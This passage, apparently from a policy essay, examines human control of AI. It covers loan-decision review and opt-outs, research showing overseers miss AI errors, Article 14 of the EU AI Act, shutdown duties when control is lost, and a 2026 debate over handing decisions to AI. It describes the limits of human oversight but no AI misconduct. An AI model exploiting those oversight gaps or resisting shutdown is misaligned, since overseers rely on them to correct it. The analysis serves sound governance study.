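| Human control of technology (general) | Mostly the people who build or run the system | Before or during use | 23 (64%) |
| Human review of automated decisions | A person affected by a decision | After the decision | 12 (33%) |
| Ability to opt out of automated decisions | A person whom a decision would affect | Before the decision | 3 (8%) |

All but two of the theme's 25 documents include the general principle, so the theme's total of 69% mostly reflects broad statements that people should stay in control of AI.

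Far fewer documents give any power to the people affected by automated decisions. Between 12 and 15 documents (33% to 42% of the sample) include human review or an opt-out, depending on how many include both. Quoting the theme's 69% figure as support for a right to challenge a computer's decision considerably overstates that support.

### A refused loan

Suppose a baker applies for a loan to open a second shop. The bank's AI system turns her down because her income varies from month to month. She might want any of four things:

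- Opting out: before the decision, she asks for a loan officer to assess her application instead of the AI system.
- Human review: after the refusal, she asks for a bank employee to look at the application again, with the power to change the result.
- Appeal: she challenges the refusal, perhaps arguing that the system misread seasonal income, and the bank or an outside body has to rule on her challenge.
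- Remedy: the refusal turns out to be wrong and has cost her the lease on the new shop, so the bank compensates her.

The general principle gives her none of these, but it would let the bank's staff suspend the system if they noticed that it was refusing almost every self-employed applicant.

Principled Artificial Intelligence puts appeals and remedies under accountability because they make an institution answer for its decisions, while human review concerns who decides. In practice, one meeting with a loan officer could be both a review and an appeal, and some of the documents merge the two. Similarly, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, allows a bank to make some fully automated decisions, but the applicant can then ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

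A bank could still provide one without the other. It could use a second AI system to handle appeals, which would give the baker a hearing without a human reviewer. Or an employee could re-examine her file on request but refuse to hear her arguments.

An opt-out is the only one of the four she has to use before she knows the result. It helps her only if the bank tells her that an AI system will decide and the human route isn't much slower or more expensive. It probably also costs the bank the most, because the bank has to keep enough loan officers to do the work the AI system was meant to take over. That may be why so few documents include it.

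### From advice to duty

The documents also differ in how much they demand. Smart Dubai, a government office, advised organisations to "consider" offering an opt-out, so a bank could follow the advice without offering one.

The Asilomar AI Principles state that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, but they don't specify which humans. If a bank's managers choose to delegate loan decisions, they satisfy the principle even if the applicants had no say.

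In a later discussion of this principle by the Future of Life Institute, John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE (an engineers' association), argued that humans should stay in the loop until there was evidence that removing them would be beneficial "more often than not". This test puts the burden of proof on the people who want to automate, which the principle itself does not. But the bar is low if taken literally, because a system could pass by doing slightly better than people in most cases, even if it did far worse in the rest.

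Microsoft was more practical. It wanted developers to work out when a system should seek human input in a critical situation, and how the system should hand over control in a way the person taking over can understand.

Access Now, a digital rights group, and the Public Voice, a civil society coalition, treated human review as a right. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives everyone "the right to a final determination made by a person". Read literally, this would require a person to make the final decision on every loan, whether or not the applicant asked for it. In its explanatory memorandum, the coalition accepts that nobody can insert a human decision before each action of a self-driving car, and in such cases it asks only for a human assessment after the system has failed. Loan decisions are slow enough for a person to make them beforehand, so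 the literal reading could still apply to them.

The guidelines also contain the strictest rule on control, which is that an institution must terminate an AI system "if human control of the system is no longer possible". The Public Voice called this the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system.

However, an institution that has completely lost control of a system may be unable to fulfill this duty to switch it off. For example, a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot delete other people's copies. The duty is therefore useful mainly as a reason to act early, by keeping a reliable way to shut the system down and deciding in advance which warning signs would trigger a shutdown. The guidelines do not specify a shutdown method or the warning signs.

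### Able to stop it, unable to follow it

The general principle concerns people's ability to intervene. An engineer supervising an AI agent that is rewriting a hospital's appointment software might have a working stop button but be able to follow only a few of the hundreds of changes the agent makes each hour. It is unclear whether she controls the agent.

She probably does by the wording of most broad statements. Research on "meaningful human control" is stricter and sets two conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as tracking, which means that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons, and tracing, which means that a responsible person understands the system and can change it. A system that runs by itself and allows intervention only in an emergency fails the tracking condition. A system whose manager is formally responsible for it,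 but can neither understand nor change it, fails the tracing condition. The engineer's position is weak on both conditions.

Her button is still useful if appointments start to vanish, because she can stop the agent without knowing why they are vanishing. That works when the harm is visible and stopping is safe. It does little if the agent has made an error that no one will notice for three months, and stopping the agent halfway through moving patient records could make things worse.

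Microsoft partly addresses this problem with its condition that the person taking over should understand the handover. The European expert group's fallback plan also helps if the agent stops to ask the engineer. But many of the documents contain only a demand for human control, which does not distinguish her from someone who fully understands the agent's work.

### Evidence on human oversight

By the early 2020s governments were relying heavily on human overseers, which Ben Green of the University of Michigan thought was a mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial American risk-assessment tools.

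Green found that most research suggested people could not reliably provide the oversight the policies required. Green also found that, as a result, the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto junior staff. Green proposed that an agency should instead have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then win public approval.

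People may ignore a computer's recommendations as well as trust them too much. In Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Good oversight means accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones, which people can't do by always following it or always ignoring it.

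Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Say an AI system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. A loan officer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns only 4% of the correct decisions:

errors corrected: 0.60 × 50 = 30

errors added: 0.04 × 950 = 38

The bank ends up with 58 errors instead of 50. If the system improves until it makes only ten errors, the same officer corrects six and adds about 40. As systems get more accurate, a human checker has to be more and more careful about overruling them just to avoid doing harm. (This treats all errors as equally bad. A bank might accept a few extra mistakes if the officer caught the most serious ones.)

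Recent experiments suggest that the problem persists with chatbots. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

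If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by roughly 23 percentage points, a big loss for doctors who had just trained to spot such mistakes. However, the comparison group received good advice from ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of useful help on those cases rather than doctors being misled. The trial was also small.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing that most but not all were correct. In one, some participants first had to consider the system's arguments for both possible answers to each question. This made them more accurate when the system was wrong, but it brought no overall advantage. In the other, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the system's answers, even the incorrect ones.

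The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more optimistic results and concluded that the human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI models did not. This matters a lot for the general principle because that advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Designing oversight that works

Supporters of human oversight can reply that most organisations have never tried to do it properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that detecting errors depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An organisation can improve each of these. It can also check whether oversight reduces harm overall, counting the harm that overseers cause when they intervene wrongly, as in the loan arithmetic above.

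Several of the proposed improvements are inexpensive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, showing them its confidence and limits when they decide, and ensuring that overriding it does not harm their careers. A loan officer whose manager counts files per hour has a good reason to click "approve" rather than override the system. In Hindi (2025), *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Green similarly observed that people who check automated decisions often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

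Cases known to be wrong could be used to test reviewers as well as train them. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff watch, which keeps the staff alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A bank could do the same by mixing bad loan decisions into the ones its staff review, and publish the results. That would also provide the kind of evidence that Green wanted agencies to produce, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

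This method needs someone who knows the right answer. It suits loan decisions and X-ray readings, but it is much harder to apply to an AI agent doing research that no available expert can check.

Human review on request may also work better than the evidence on oversight suggests. Green's survey covered people who judge an algorithm's output as it appears. A reviewer who hears from the baker sees a case that someone has a reason to dispute, along with information the system never had, such as her bakery's accounts for previous summers. Errors should be more common among disputed cases than among all decisions, so a reviewer's intervention is more likely to help. But review on request doesn't help people who don't know they can ask for it or don't realise that the decision was wrong.

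### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The general principle has since become law in Europe, at least on paper. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that banks use to assess whether a person is creditworthy. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
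- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This is far more specific than the statements of 2019, and it directly addresses the case of the engineer who has a button but can't follow the agent. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

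The item on automation bias is the weakest. The law requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of this tendency, but the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. A requirement to measure how often overseers catch planted errors would be harder to satisfy with token training.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 paper on human involvement in AI systems, argues that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require only that a human take part in the decision, while this article of the AI Act requires effective oversight. An employee who signs off whatever the system recommends takes part in the decisions without overseeing them. A supervisor who monitors the system and steps in when needed may protect applicants better, even without seeing each case.

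That point about the quality of decisions is fair, but the two laws also give power to different people. Article 14 equips the bank's staff to intervene but doesn't entitle the baker to ask them to. For human review, she still has to rely on the GDPR, which helps only if the decision was fully automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court widened that route somewhat by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The GDPR also comes closest to an opt-out because it starts from a right not to be subject to such decisions, but its exceptions cover many contracts and cases where the person has explicitly consented.

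Article 14 does not yet bind the bank either. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring, recruitment and other stand-alone uses (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the end of 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human behind such a system has real power to intervene.

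### The dispute of November 2026

Public debate has moved from the control of single decisions to the control of society as a whole. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, dated 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) described a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Mills reported that some people at the AI company Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced systems could eventually take over some decision-making.

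Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report's account of his views the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against losing "agency and control". It also notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

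All three executives were discussing the general principle as it appears in the Asilomar list, which concerns whether people should delegate decisions to AI at all. Amodei's reference to "democratic processes" also gives at least a partial answer to which humans should choose, which the Asilomar principle does not. Hagendorff found that only one of the 21 earlier guidelines he surveyed, the Montreal Declaration, addressed democratic control of AI.

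Rejecting a handover of control is easier than telling when one has happened. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, The Straits Times reported. Nobody has surrendered control of the company to Claude, but the more code a model writes, the more human control depends on whether the people responsible can still understand and check that code.

Five days after the Axios article, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants countries to adopt, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". This is again the general principle, but it improves on most of the 2019 versions because it includes noticing the problem as well as having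 the power to act. None of the four guardrails gives individuals a right to human review or an opt-out.

Burnham wants to reach an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami. To cover the engineer with the stop button, the standards will need to include a test of whether she can tell that something is wrong.
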